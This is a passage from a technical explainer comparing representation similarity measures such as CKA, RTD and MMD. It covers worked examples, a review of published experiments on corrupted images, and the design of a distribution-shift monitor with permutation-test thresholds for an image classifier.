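At a threshold of 0.3 in the example, the link between the van's and the lorry's second vertices closes a loop from $O$ through the van's and the lorry's vertices and back to $O$. The loop stays open until triangles fill it at the clean distance of 0.9. Clusters that merge too early thus become loops in the doubled graph, so RTD needs only the bars that belong to loops. Loops that exist in the combined graph but not yet in the clean one also add bars.

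The sum of the bar lengths is the divergence in one direction. Swapping $w$ and $\tilde{w}$ gives the divergence in the other direction, which compares the combined graph with the corrupted one. The RTD score is usually the average of the two. Because RTD takes a lot of computation, the algorithm runs on random samples of 500 pictures each and averages the results. Barannikov and colleagues found that about 10 samples are usually enough.

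### RTD-Lite

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, introduced a faster variant that tracks merging clusters and leaves out the loops of the combined graph. It relies on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. As the threshold grows, clusters merge exactly when it reaches the length of a link in this tree. The total discrepancy between the merging thresholds of two graphs is therefore a difference of tree lengths:

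$$\text{RTD-Lite}(w,\tilde{w}) = \text{MST}(w) - \text{MST}\big(\min(w,\tilde{w})\big),$$

where both matrices have first been divided by their 0.9 quantiles. Computing a tree takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of pictures, and no bars are needed.

### A worked example with four pictures

A layer with a single activation might give four clean pictures the values 0, 1, 10 and 11. The network assigns values below 5.5 to one class and values above 5.5 to another. If a corruption changes the four values to 0, 1, 2 and 3, the predicted class changes for the third and fourth pictures, so disagreement is 0.5.

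CKA first subtracts the means (5.5 and 1.5). The products of the paired values then add up to 21, the squared clean values to 101 and the squared corrupted values to 5. CKA is $21^2/(101 \times 5) = 0.87$, so 1−CKA is about 0.13. The distance is small because the pictures have kept their order and a plot of the corrupted values against the clean ones is still roughly a straight line.

For RTD-Lite, the six clean distances are 1, 1, 9, 10, 10 and 11, with a 0.9 quantile of 10.5 if one interpolates between the two largest. The corrupted distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, with a quantile of 2.5. In all three graphs, the shortest tree links each picture to the next:

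| Link | Clean | Corrupted | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| first to second | 0.095 | 0.400 | 0.095 |
| second to third | 0.857 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| third to fourth | 0.095 | 0.400 | 0.095 |
| Tree length | 1.048 | 1.200 | 0.590 |

The first direction gives 1.048 − 0.590 = 0.457 (computed before rounding) and the second gives 1.200 − 0.590 = 0.610, so the mean is 0.533. The 0.457 is a single bar, which appears because the gap between the two classes closes. The 0.610 is two bars of 0.305, which appear because the distance within each pair grows relative to the size of the whole cloud. The full RTD gives the same values because these points form no loops.

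Other corruptions of the same four pictures show what the measures respond to:

| Corrupted values | Change | Disagreement | 1−CKA | RTD-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | classes move together | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.533 |
| 0, 10, 1, 11 | second and third swap places | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.762 |
| 20, 21, 30, 31 | all move by 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0.1, 1, 1.1 | all shrink to a tenth | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
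| 11, 10, 1, 0 | mirror image | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, CKA and RTD-Lite both respond strongly to a swap that no unpaired distance can detect. The full RTD is 1.524, twice the RTD-Lite value, because it includes a loop through all four pictures, formed by the short links of the two versions together, that RTD-Lite leaves out.

In the last three rows, both measures show no change although at least half of the predictions have changed. CKA subtracts the column means and divides by the overall size. RTD uses only distances between points, which stay the same when all the points shift together, and divides them by a quantile. Rotation and reflection leave inner products and distances unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues list both CKA and RTD as invariant to translation, scaling by a common factor, and rotation or reflection.

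These invariances make sense for comparing models. Two networks that start from different random weights may learn the same features but store them in a different order or at a different scale, and each network's later layers adapt to its own coordinates, so a comparison should ignore these differences. But a shift monitor is applied to one network whose later layers are fixed. The boundary at 5.5 stays where it is when the points move by 20. Klabunde and colleagues similarly warn against applying such measures to a model's outputs, because a measure that ignores column order would treat confident predictions of two different classes as equivalent.

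Translation invariance in particular could cause CKA and RTD to miss a shift, because they ignore any change in the mean of the representations, even if each activation shifts by a different amount. Schneider and colleagues found that changes in the means and variances of activations are associated with a classifier's errors. Anyone who uses CKA or RTD to test for shift should at least record the distance between the two means as well. Unpaired distances such as MMD and the Fréchet distance already take changes in the mean into account.

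### Synthetic clusters and rings

To argue for RTD over CKA, Barannikov and colleagues started with artificial point clouds. They drew 300 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, split them into 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 or 12 clusters, and moved the clusters onto a circle of radius 10. They compared the original cloud with each split version, arguing that a good measure should rise with the number of clusters. They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is the share of pairs of split versions that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

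RTD scored 1.0 and CKA 0.23. Seven versions make 21 pairs, so CKA's score means it put about 13 pairs in the right order and 8 in the wrong order. Changing the kernel did not help, as three CKA variants with a distance-based kernel scored 0.23, 0.04 and 0.14.

The second test began with 500 points on five concentric rings and merged the rings step by step into one. RTD scored 0.8, which means one wrong pair out of ten, and CKA scored −0.2. The third test used real data. The team made five maps of handwritten digits with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional data on a plane, and varied how many neighbours it considers for each point. RTD rose steadily with the difference between the settings, but by CKA, the map with 10 neighbours was closer to the one with 200 than to the one with 20.

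Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, independently repeated the clusters and rings experiments and found the same contrast. They also found that a version of CKA that uses only each point's nearest neighbours ranks both correctly if the number of neighbours is small enough. So CKA seems to fail because it gives large distances too much weight, not because it uses kernels.

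These tests favour RTD by design, because the quantity to be ranked is the number of clusters or rings. A corruption rarely splits one cloud of points into twelve and is more likely to push existing class clusters together. It then matters whether the clusters cross the classifier's boundary, but none of these tests includes one. The gap between RTD and CKA can be much smaller on trained networks. Tulchinskii and colleagues trained the same image network ten times and used each measure to match a given layer to the corresponding layer in another copy. RTD and RTD-Lite identified the correct layer 98% of the time, and CKA did so 96% of the time.

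RTD also takes far longer to compute than CKA. The cluster test took 19.7 seconds with RTD and 0.07 seconds with CKA, and the ring test took 144 seconds with RTD and 0.7 seconds with CKA. Tulchinskii and colleagues later compared representations of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. RTD-Lite finished in 3.75 minutes and CKA in 36 minutes, while RTD ran out of GPU memory. CKA probably took that long because the program built the full 50,000 by 50,000 table of similarities. The second form of the linear formula needs only $D$ by $D$ tables, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of images and should be far less than 36 minutes for a layer of moderate width.

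### Changing CKA without changing predictions

A measure that gives large distances too much weight should react strongly when a few points move far away. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that linear CKA does. They take a set of representations, leave a subset $S$ in place and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows without limit, the CKA between the original and the altered set tends to

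$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of points in $S$, the representations $x$ have mean zero, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of directions in which the cloud varies.

CKA does not depend on position, so if $S$ is a single point, moving all the others away from it is the same as moving that point away from them. With 500 pictures, an effective dimension of 25 and a typical picture as the outlier, the limit is about 0.01, so moving one picture can bring CKA down from 1 almost to 0. In the four-picture example, moving the last picture from 11 to 1,000 changes no prediction, because the picture only moves deeper into its own class, but 1−CKA rises to 0.59, more than four times its value when the classes merged.

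Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the last-layer representations of 10,000 images, fitted linear boundaries between the classes, and moved one whole class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. CKA between the original and altered sets quickly fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier could still classify both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image had a similar effect but took a much greater distance, so in practice an ordinary outlier may change CKA little.

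They then trained the network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers and to keep its outputs the same. They made all layers look alike, or all look different, with accuracy falling only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also produced pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot in the grid of CKA values. In one of the altered networks, training had moved part of a single class far away from the rest, much as the theorem would suggest.

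CKA can also stay high when the representations have changed in an important way. Davari and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues, who removed the low-variance directions from a set of representations. CKA barely changed, even when the removal clearly reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on the representations. A mild blur that erases a faint but useful feature might also leave CKA almost unchanged.

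None of this shows that noise or blur moves representations in these ways. Davari and colleagues say that the problematic transformations may never arise in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together. For a shift test, plotting how far each picture's representation has moved would be an easy safeguard, because it would show whether a low CKA comes from the whole set or from a few pictures.

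RTD, like CKA, can respond to harmless moves. Islam and colleagues moved two separate groups of points further apart, leaving the clusters intact. CKA fell and RTD rose. They suspect that RTD loses local detail because it combines many scales. The division by the 0.9 quantile probably contributes too. If the four pictures move from 0, 1, 10 and 11 to 0, 1, 100 and 101, the quantile grows about tenfold, so the unchanged distance within each pair shrinks to about a tenth of its previous value after scaling. RTD is then 0.149 although no prediction has changed. CKA does better here, with 1−CKA at only 0.01.

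### Long bars, sample size and two alternatives

On the cluster test, RTD-Lite fell every time the number of clusters rose, giving a Kendall correlation of −1.0. Tulchinskii and colleagues count this as a success because the absolute value is the highest possible, and they suggest that many clusters on a circle begin to resemble a single cluster again. But the sign matters for a monitor, because the largest change would give the smallest distance. Reversing the sign would not solve this, because RTD-Lite's correlation on the ring test was positive (0.8, the same as RTD's).

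Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, repeated the cluster test, found the same inversion and raised further objections to the whole family. RTD has no upper limit, and its value depends on the number of points, since more points produce more bars, so a score of 15 means little by itself. Always using 500 pictures avoids part of this problem, but the scores of two layers or two networks may still not be comparable. The two directions can also differ widely, by 7.7 to 13.1 in the cluster test, and averaging them hides this difference.

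They also found that a few very long bars can dominate the sum. In one comparison of two language models on 1,000 texts, a single bar accounted for most of the RTD-Lite score. A picture that the corruption moves far from all the others would have this effect, because its distance to its nearest neighbour becomes one long bar. In another of their comparisons, though, the three longest bars (0.60, 0.59 and 0.56) made up only about 2% of the total of 80.

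Wang and Hu propose two replacements. Symmetric Representation Topology Divergence (SRTD) compares the element-wise minimum of the two distance matrices with their element-wise maximum, whose graph links two pictures only if they are close in both versions. This needs one computation instead of two. The fast version is again a difference of tree lengths:

$$\text{SRTD-lite}(w,\tilde{w}) = \text{MST}\big(\max(w,\tilde{w})\big) - \text{MST}\big(\min(w,\tilde{w})\big).$$

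For the pictures that moved to 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is 1.657 − 0.590 = 1.067. Both SRTD and SRTD-lite rose with the number of clusters in the synthetic test, so including the maximum corrects the inverted trend there. But both are still sums of bar lengths with no upper limit, and Wang and Hu found that long bars can dominate SRTD-lite too.

Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS) takes every link in either version's minimum spanning tree, ranks these links by length in each version, and computes Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. A second form ranks the links by the threshold at which their two ends first join the same cluster. Because NTS compares ranks instead of summing lengths, the result always lies between −1 and 1, and one very long link can change only a few ranks.

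Wang and Hu tested this on ten small networks trained on CIFAR-10. With NTS and CKA, similarity between layers fell steadily with the number of layers between them. With SRTD-lite, however, an early layer could come out closer to the last layer than a middle one did. A practical weakness of NTS is that its scores on language models were unexpectedly low unless the team first rescaled every activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

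Ranks discard even more information useful for detecting shift than RTD does. Suppose a corruption moves the four pictures to 0, 1, 4 and 5. The gap between the classes shrinks from 9 to 3 and all four pictures are now on the same side of the boundary, so disagreement is 0.5. But the middle link is still the longest and the two outer links are still equal, so NTS is 1, its value for identical representations. If the pictures move further, to 0, 1, 2 and 3, all three links have the same length and the rank correlation is undefined. RTD-Lite is positive in both cases.

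## The ResNet-20 experiment with four corruptions, and what its correlations show

Barannikov and colleagues also tested corrupted pictures in the 2022 paper that contains the cluster and ring tests. They trained a ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 20 layers, on CIFAR pictures. They then altered the test pictures with noise, Gaussian blur, loss of colour or a change of hue, increasing the strength of each alteration in steps. At each step they used RTD and 1−CKA to compare the network's representations of the altered and original pictures, and averaged the results over five random batches of 500 test pictures.

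The network stays fixed and every corrupted image is compared with its clean version, so the distance is zero at strength zero and any increase comes from the corruption.

### The curves and their correlation with disagreement

Both distances rose as each corruption grew stronger. Barannikov and colleagues call this a sanity check, a test that any reasonable measure ought to pass, and their evidence is a figure. Both distances pass, so the check does not distinguish RTD from CKA. They also rescaled the curves for plotting, which makes the shapes easy to compare, but readers cannot tell whether an RTD of, say, 5 corresponds to mild noise or to heavy blur. For hue, the steady rise suggests that the strengths stopped at about half a turn of the colour wheel.

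To tell the measures apart, they correlated each with disagreement, which they first divided by one minus the mean accuracy $a$ of the predictions:

$$\text{normalised disagreement} = \frac{\text{disagreement}}{1-a}.$$

The reason is that wrong answers can differ at random, so two sets of inaccurate predictions tend to disagree more than two accurate ones. The published version of the paper gives these correlations:

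| Corruption | RTD with disagreement | 1−CKA with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.966 | 0.927 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.982 | 0.913 |
| Grayscale | 0.990 | 0.928 |
| Hue | 0.978 | 0.927 |

These are presumably Pearson correlations, because the rank correlation of two curves that rise at every step is exactly 1. RTD has the higher correlation in all four rows. It also did better in the paper's similar comparisons between a network at different stages of training and between a network before and after retraining on a new task. Barannikov and colleagues call the match between RTD and disagreement striking and leave its cause to further research.

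### The ranking reverses for the error rate

Disagreement is only a stand-in for what an operator cares about, which is how many pictures the classifier gets wrong. The appendix to the published paper gives the correlations with the error rate:

| Corruption | RTD with error rate | 1−CKA with error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.982 | 0.966 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.963 | 0.999 |
| Grayscale | 0.856 | 0.958 |
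| Hue | 0.935 | 0.944 |

1−CKA correlates better with the error rate for blur, grayscale and hue, and RTD does so only for noise. The gap for hue is too small to mean much, but the gap for grayscale is larger than any in the first table. The appendix also covers zoom, brightness, contrast and rotation, and for each of them RTD correlates better with disagreement and 1−CKA with the error rate. The ranking therefore reverses for seven of the eight corruptions, which seems unlikely to be chance. An engineer would choose RTD from the first table alone, but probably CKA from the second.

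The shapes of the curves may explain this. When a weak corruption begins to move the representations, the first pictures to change predicted class are those beside a class boundary, and their number grows roughly in proportion to the distance moved. If the boundaries are well placed, a picture right beside one is about equally likely to belong to either class, so the first changes correct nearly as many predictions as they spoil. Disagreement therefore rises immediately, while the error rate stays almost flat at first and rises later.

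The two distances differ in a similar way. RTD adds up differences between pairwise distances, so for small movements it grows roughly in proportion to the movement. CKA is the cosine of an angle $\theta$, and for a small angle

$$1 - \cos\theta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2,$$

so doubling the angle quadruples 1−CKA. In the four-picture example, moving the upper pair from 10 and 11 to 8 and 9, and then to 6 and 7, raises RTD-Lite from 0.039 to 0.103 but 1−CKA from 0.0006 to 0.0043, a factor of 2.6 against a factor of 7. RTD thus starts like disagreement, and 1−CKA starts like the error rate.

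Dividing disagreement by $1-a$ makes it differ more from the error rate at high corruption strengths. Suppose the classifier gets 8% of clean pictures wrong and $a$ is the average of its accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures. At some strength the error rate is 0.62 and disagreement is 0.60, so normalised disagreement is 0.60/0.35 = 1.71. At a greater strength the error rate is 0.82 and disagreement is 0.80, so normalised disagreement is 0.80/0.45 = 1.78. Disagreement has risen by a third, but normalised disagreement has risen by only 4%. A distance that levels off early will therefore match normalised disagreement well and the error rate badly, regardless of how good a monitor it is.

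If this explanation is right, taking the square root of 1−CKA could remove much of the gap between RTD and CKA. Another experiment in the paper offers some evidence for this. Barannikov and colleagues trained four networks from different random starting weights and another four by a method that needs less computation but is known to produce less varied networks. Disagreement and RTD were each about a third lower in the second group, while 1−CKA was about two thirds lower. They conclude that RTD measures variety on the same scale as disagreement. However, the square root of 1−CKA would have been only about 40% lower, close to the other two.

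Taking the square root does not change which pictures set off a monitor's alarm, since $1-\text{CKA} > 0.04$ whenever $\sqrt{1-\text{CKA}} > 0.2$, and vice versa. If such a change of scale can remove a distance's advantage in Pearson correlation, that advantage does not mean the distance detects shift better.

### Any two rising curves correlate strongly

Take the numbers $s = 0, 1, \dots, 10$ and their squares. The first series is a straight line and the second a parabola, and nothing connects them except that both rise. Their Pearson correlation is

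$$r(s, s^2) = \frac{1100}{\sqrt{110 \times 11858}} = 0.963.$$

That is higher than every correlation between 1−CKA and disagreement in the first table, and just below the value for RTD and noise. Even $s$ and $s^3$ have a correlation of 0.909. So when both curves rise, as the sanity check requires, that alone is almost enough to produce a correlation above 0.9. The tables give some information about the shapes of the curves, but very little about whether the distance and the changed predictions have a common cause beyond the corruption setting.

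The choice of strengths also affects the correlations. The correlation between $s$ and $s^2$ is 0.995 over $s = 5$ to 10, instead of 0.963, although the curves are the same. This difference is about as large as the one between RTD and 1−CKA for noise.

The experiment could easily have included a control that correlated disagreement with the corruption strength, or with the distance between the clean and corrupted pixels. If the width of the blur alone predicted disagreement with a correlation of 0.98, RTD's 0.982 would show only that RTD rises with blur. I expect corruption strength to predict disagreement quite well for noise and blur, though perhaps less well for hue.

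A correlation also doesn't give the rule for converting one quantity into the other, which a monitor needs. The best straight line through the squares is $10s - 15$, which gives −15 instead of 0 at $s = 0$ and 35 instead of 25 at $s = 5$. The correlation is 0.963 despite errors of this size, and the error at $s = 0$ is in the range where a monitor would have to give an early warning.

Barannikov and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each corruption, so the relation between RTD and disagreement could also differ between corruptions. Suppose disagreement is 0.05 times RTD under noise and 0.02 times RTD under a hue change. Both correlations are then 1, but an RTD of 10 means half the predictions have changed under noise and a fifth under the hue change. An operator who does not know what has gone wrong with the camera cannot tell which fraction applies. Schneider and colleagues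 encountered the same problem with means and variances.

### From a correlation to an alarm

The experiment sets no threshold and reports no false alarm rate. Its design could not have produced a meaningful one, because at strength zero it compares each picture with itself. Any positive threshold therefore gives no false alarms, which is never true of a live stream.

There is also little practical need for RTD when the clean pictures, the corrupted ones and the network are all available, because both sets can be run through the network and the changed predictions counted. This count is exact and takes far less computation than RTD. The experiment is useful mainly as evidence that the geometry of the representations changes along with the predictions. It leaves open whether an unpaired distance would detect the same change. ResNet-20 is also tiny, with about 270,000 weights compared with some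 25 million for ResNet-50, and its results may not carry over to larger networks.

An experiment on a language model shows that a distance measure can correlate well with damage and still give a late alarm. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took BERT's representations of sentences and deleted their principal components, the directions along which the representations vary, starting with those of least variance. They measured the damage by training a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using what was left. Their threshold was the average distance between networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

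At the last layer, 1−CKA passed this threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted, when the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after rotating one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible, passed its threshold at about 85% deletion, with accuracy at 70%. Yet in a larger version of the test, with ten networks and 14 levels of deletion, the rank correlation between 1−CKA and the loss of accuracy was fairly high, at 0.75.

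The threshold is strict for a shift monitor, which compares a network with itself and could use a lower value. Still, the result shows that correlation and sensitivity do not always go together. Ding and colleagues trace CKA's weakness to its dependence on the directions of largest variance, which are removed last.

### Comparisons across models

The corruption experiment keeps the network fixed and changes the pictures, whereas most research on CKA and RTD compares different networks on the same pictures. The link between distance and disagreement is much weaker when networks are compared, which suggests that it is not a general property of representations.

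The broadest evidence comes from *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that applies six tests to 24 similarity measures. One tests whether networks with less similar representations also give more different outputs. For each type of network and each dataset, the team trained ten copies that differ only in their random seed, which makes 45 pairs. They measured how similar the last hidden layers of each pair were on clean pictures, then computed the Spearman correlation between similarity and disagreement. In the table below, a positive value means that less similar representations go with more disagreement. ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes, CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ViT stands for vision transformer.

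| Network | CKA, ImageNet-100 | RTD, ImageNet-100 | CKA, CIFAR-100 | RTD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.37 | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.03 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| VGG-11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| VGG-19 | −0.24 | −0.29 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| ViT-L/32 | −0.02 | −0.23 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

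On ImageNet-100, the average correlation with disagreement is 0.06 for CKA and 0.04 for RTD, so both measures are weak indicators of disagreement there. On CIFAR-100, the averages are 0.26 and 0.22. RTD does better than CKA in only 6 of the 14 cases, whereas it was clearly ahead in the corruption experiment. For ResNet-18, the sign of CKA's correlation depends on the dataset.

CKA did better when Klabunde and colleagues replaced disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of all classes and not just the top class. Its average correlation on CIFAR-100 rose to 0.52, and RTD's to 0.35. This seems natural, since any movement of a representation shifts the probabilities, while the predicted class changes only when the representation crosses a boundary. The benchmark's best overall measure for vision networks was Jaccard similarity, which counts how many of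 a picture's nearest neighbours are the same in both sets of representations.

The one pair of very high values, for ViT-L/32 on CIFAR-100, may hold the key to the rest. For the same ten networks, CKA and RTD also correlated at 0.90 and 0.93 with differences in accuracy, so some of the copies had probably trained much worse than others. Elsewhere, networks that differ only in their seed disagree with each other to a similar degree, and there is little variation for a distance to follow. The corruption experiment, by contrast, runs from no disagreement at all to a great deal. Suppose that a distance correlates with disagreement at 0.97 over a wide range. If the spread of disagreement shrinks to a tenth and the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation falls to

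$$\frac{0.97 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{1 - 0.97^2 + 0.97^2 \times 0.1^2}} = 0.37.$$

So the low correlations in *ReSi* do not contradict the high ones in the corruption experiment, but they suggest that the high ones depend a lot on the wide range of corruption strengths. A monitor meant to detect a slight loss of focus also works in a narrow range, where the correlation is probably much lower than 0.97.

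### Predicting robustness from clean pictures

Ding and colleagues also compared networks across seeds, but by their accuracy on corrupted pictures. They trained 100 copies of ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10. The copies were nearly equal on clean pictures, with an average accuracy of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but their accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C corruptions varied noticeably. For each corruption, the team took the most accurate copy as a reference and tested whether copies with representations further from the reference's had a larger gap in accuracy to it.

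The distances hardly tracked how far the copies differed from the reference in accuracy. Averaged over 14 layers and 19 corruptions, the Spearman correlation was 0.057 for CKA and 0.060 for the Procrustes distance. For CKA, it was 0.076 under Gaussian noise and 0.141 under Gaussian blur. Under contrast changes it was −0.145, meaning that copies more distant from the reference tended to be slightly closer to it in accuracy.

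The representations in this test all come from clean pictures, and the corrupted pictures serve only to measure accuracy. The result therefore shows that comparing two networks on clean data barely helps predict which will cope better with blur. It doesn't show whether representation distances can detect corruption, because the test doesn't measure the distance between a sharp picture and its blurred copy in one network.

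The narrow range could again be part of the reason, and Ding and colleagues raise this possibility. In another of their tests, 100 copies of a language model scored from 0 to nearly 60% on a set of unusual sentences. The correlation in that test was 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for the Procrustes distance, again using only representations of ordinary inputs.

### Similar representations, different predictions

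In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (October 2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich found that the expected link between similar representations and matching predictions was reversed by most measures, not just weak. They studied ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture designed to cause an error. For each pair of networks, they compared the similarity of the representations on pictures where the two predicted the same class with the similarity on pictures where they predicted different classes. By CKA, the Procrustes distance and RTD, the representations were more similar where the predictions differed. Only Jaccard similarity was lower there, by less than one neighbour in ten.

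Group size may have contributed, since CKA and RTD both depend on the number of images and can make a smaller group look more similar. But it would not explain why, as the networks became more robust, their representations became more similar on ImageNet while their predictions agreed less often.

The researchers traced the cause to the last layer, which turns a representation into class scores. They removed this layer from the most robust networks and trained a new one on the same representations. The new classifiers were less accurate, which normally increases disagreement, yet they agreed more often than the original ones had. The representations were already similar enough to allow this agreement, but the original last layers had divided them into classes differently.

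This explanation cannot apply to a shift monitor, because a deployed network has only one last layer, so its prediction can change only if the representation changes. In this respect, the corruption experiment is a better guide to monitoring than any comparison across models, and the 2025 result does not refute it. Klabunde and colleagues advise using similarity scores for exploration and confirming any conclusion with further experiments, which is sound advice for both monitoring and comparing models.

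A milder version of the problem remains in a single network. If a class boundary lies at 5.5, a picture that moves from 5 to 6 changes class, but one that moves four times as far, from 11 to 7, does not. The number of changed predictions therefore depends on how many pictures lie near a boundary as well as on how far they move. A depot that receives many large vans and small lorries would probably have more pictures near a boundary than one that receives mostly bicycles and articulated lorries, so the same blur could produce similar distances at both but far more errors at the first. Barannikov and colleagues drew all their batches from one test set, where the share of borderline pictures hardly varies from batch to batch, so their correlations could not have shown this effect.

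## Measuring shift when no clean copy of the image exists

A live monitor has to do without the clean copies that the ResNet-20 experiment relied on. The operator at the depot gate might set up the monitor like this:

1. Store a reference set. In the first month after installation, run the classifier on 5,000 pictures and save their representations.
2. Choose a layer. The layer just before the classification layer is a common choice. With 512 activations per picture, the reference set takes up about 10 megabytes.
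3. Collect a window, for example the latest 200 pictures.
4. Compute an unpaired distance between the window's representations and the reference set.
5. Compare the distance with a threshold derived from normal data.
6. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds the threshold.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, build a monitor of this kind with MMD as the distance. Retraining the classifier changes its representations and makes the stored ones useless, so the operator should also keep the reference images for the new network to process.

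An alarm does not show whether the classifier has become less accurate. Dolin and colleagues separate the test for changed data from a second test of whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount. The second test needs some labels, but perhaps not many. Lamaakal and colleagues' system requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs and computes an upper limit on the error rate. If the classifier gets 12 of 100 sampled pictures wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper limit of 0.24 for a single check. The system's limit is higher because it has to hold however often the system checks. If that limit exceeds a target, the system stops acting on its own predictions and moves towards retraining or restoring an earlier model.

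### MMD and the Fréchet distance

MMD converts each representation $r$ into a longer list of features $\phi(r)$, averages the lists within each set and measures the distance between the two averages. For $m$ reference representations $r_i$ and $n$ window representations $q_j$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\phi(r_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\phi(q_j)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The list $\phi(r)$ may be infinitely long, but the program never has to write it down. Expanding the square leaves only inner products, and a kernel $k(a,b) = \phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)$ supplies these directly:

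$$\text{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{mean} k(r,r') + \operatorname{mean} k(q,q') - 2\operatorname{mean} k(r,q).$$

The usual kernel is the Gaussian one, $k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2h^2}$, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MMD is small if points from different sets lie about as close together as points from the same set. With this kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. The width $h$ should be neither so small that no two points count as similar nor so large that all of them do, and many programs set it to the median distance between points.

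The Fréchet distance uses only the means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_q$ and the covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_q$ of the two sets:

$$F^2 = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_q\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_q - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_q)^{1/2}\big).$$

For a single activation, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. It needs no kernel width, but it is zero for any two distributions with the same means and covariances, even if one has two clusters and the other has one.

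Adding 20 to all four values in the earlier example left 1−CKA and RTD at zero. The two unpaired distances respond strongly, as the second row below shows (with $h = 10$ for MMD):

| Clean values 0, 1, 10, 11 become | Disagreement | 1−CKA | Fréchet distance | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 5.6 | 0.14 |
| 20, 21, 30, 31 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 1.16 |
| 0, 0.1, 1, 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 6.7 | 0.19 |
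| 0, 10, 1, 11 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 11, 10, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the worst case for both kinds of measure because every prediction has changed even though the cloud of points and the relations within it are the same as before. A lens defect seems unlikely to do this, since it would have to make the model mistake vans for bicycles and bicycles for vans.

The Fréchet distance comes out too high when the window is small. A layer with 2,048 activations has a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries, and 200 pictures are too few to determine them. If the activations were independent with variance 1, a window of 200 unshifted pictures would have an $F^2$ of about 2,800 from a very large reference set, though the true value is 0. Real activations are correlated, so the bias would probably be smaller, but it would still be present. The operator can reduce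 it by choosing a layer with fewer activations, but must still derive the threshold from windows of the same size. MMD has a much smaller bias, which disappears if the program leaves out the comparison of each point with itself.

### Setting the threshold

A permutation test derives the threshold from the two sets themselves. If nothing has shifted, it should make no difference which pictures carry the label "reference" and which carry the label "window". The program therefore pools all the pictures, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes and computes the distance again. It repeats this $B$ times, for example 999, and counts the number $b$ of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

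$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B},$$

and an alarm at $p \le 0.05$ has at most a 5% chance of being false.

In a small example, the reference set is 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the window is 20, 21, 30 and 31. There are 70 ways to divide these eight values into two groups of four. Only the real division and its mirror image reach an MMD² of 1.16, so $p = 2/70 \approx 0.03$. Four pictures are enough to detect this shift only because it is huge.

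The 5% guarantee assumes that the pictures are interchangeable, which pictures from a real camera are not. Two hundred consecutive vehicles may all arrive in the same rain shower, while the reference set covers a month of mixed weather. The permutation test will then correctly detect that the distributions differ and raise an alarm, even though the lens is fine. Dolin and colleagues explicitly assume that the samples within each period are independent draws from one distribution.

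Held-out normal windows avoid much of this problem. While the lens is still sharp, the operator collects further windows, each made of consecutive pictures as in live use, and computes the distance of each from the reference set. These distances include the effects of rain, rush hours and quiet Sundays. If the threshold is the largest of 99 such distances, the next normal window has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding it, since any of the 100 windows is equally likely to have the largest distance. This works only if the held-out windows cover the conditions that will occur later, so a threshold set in July may fail when it first snows.

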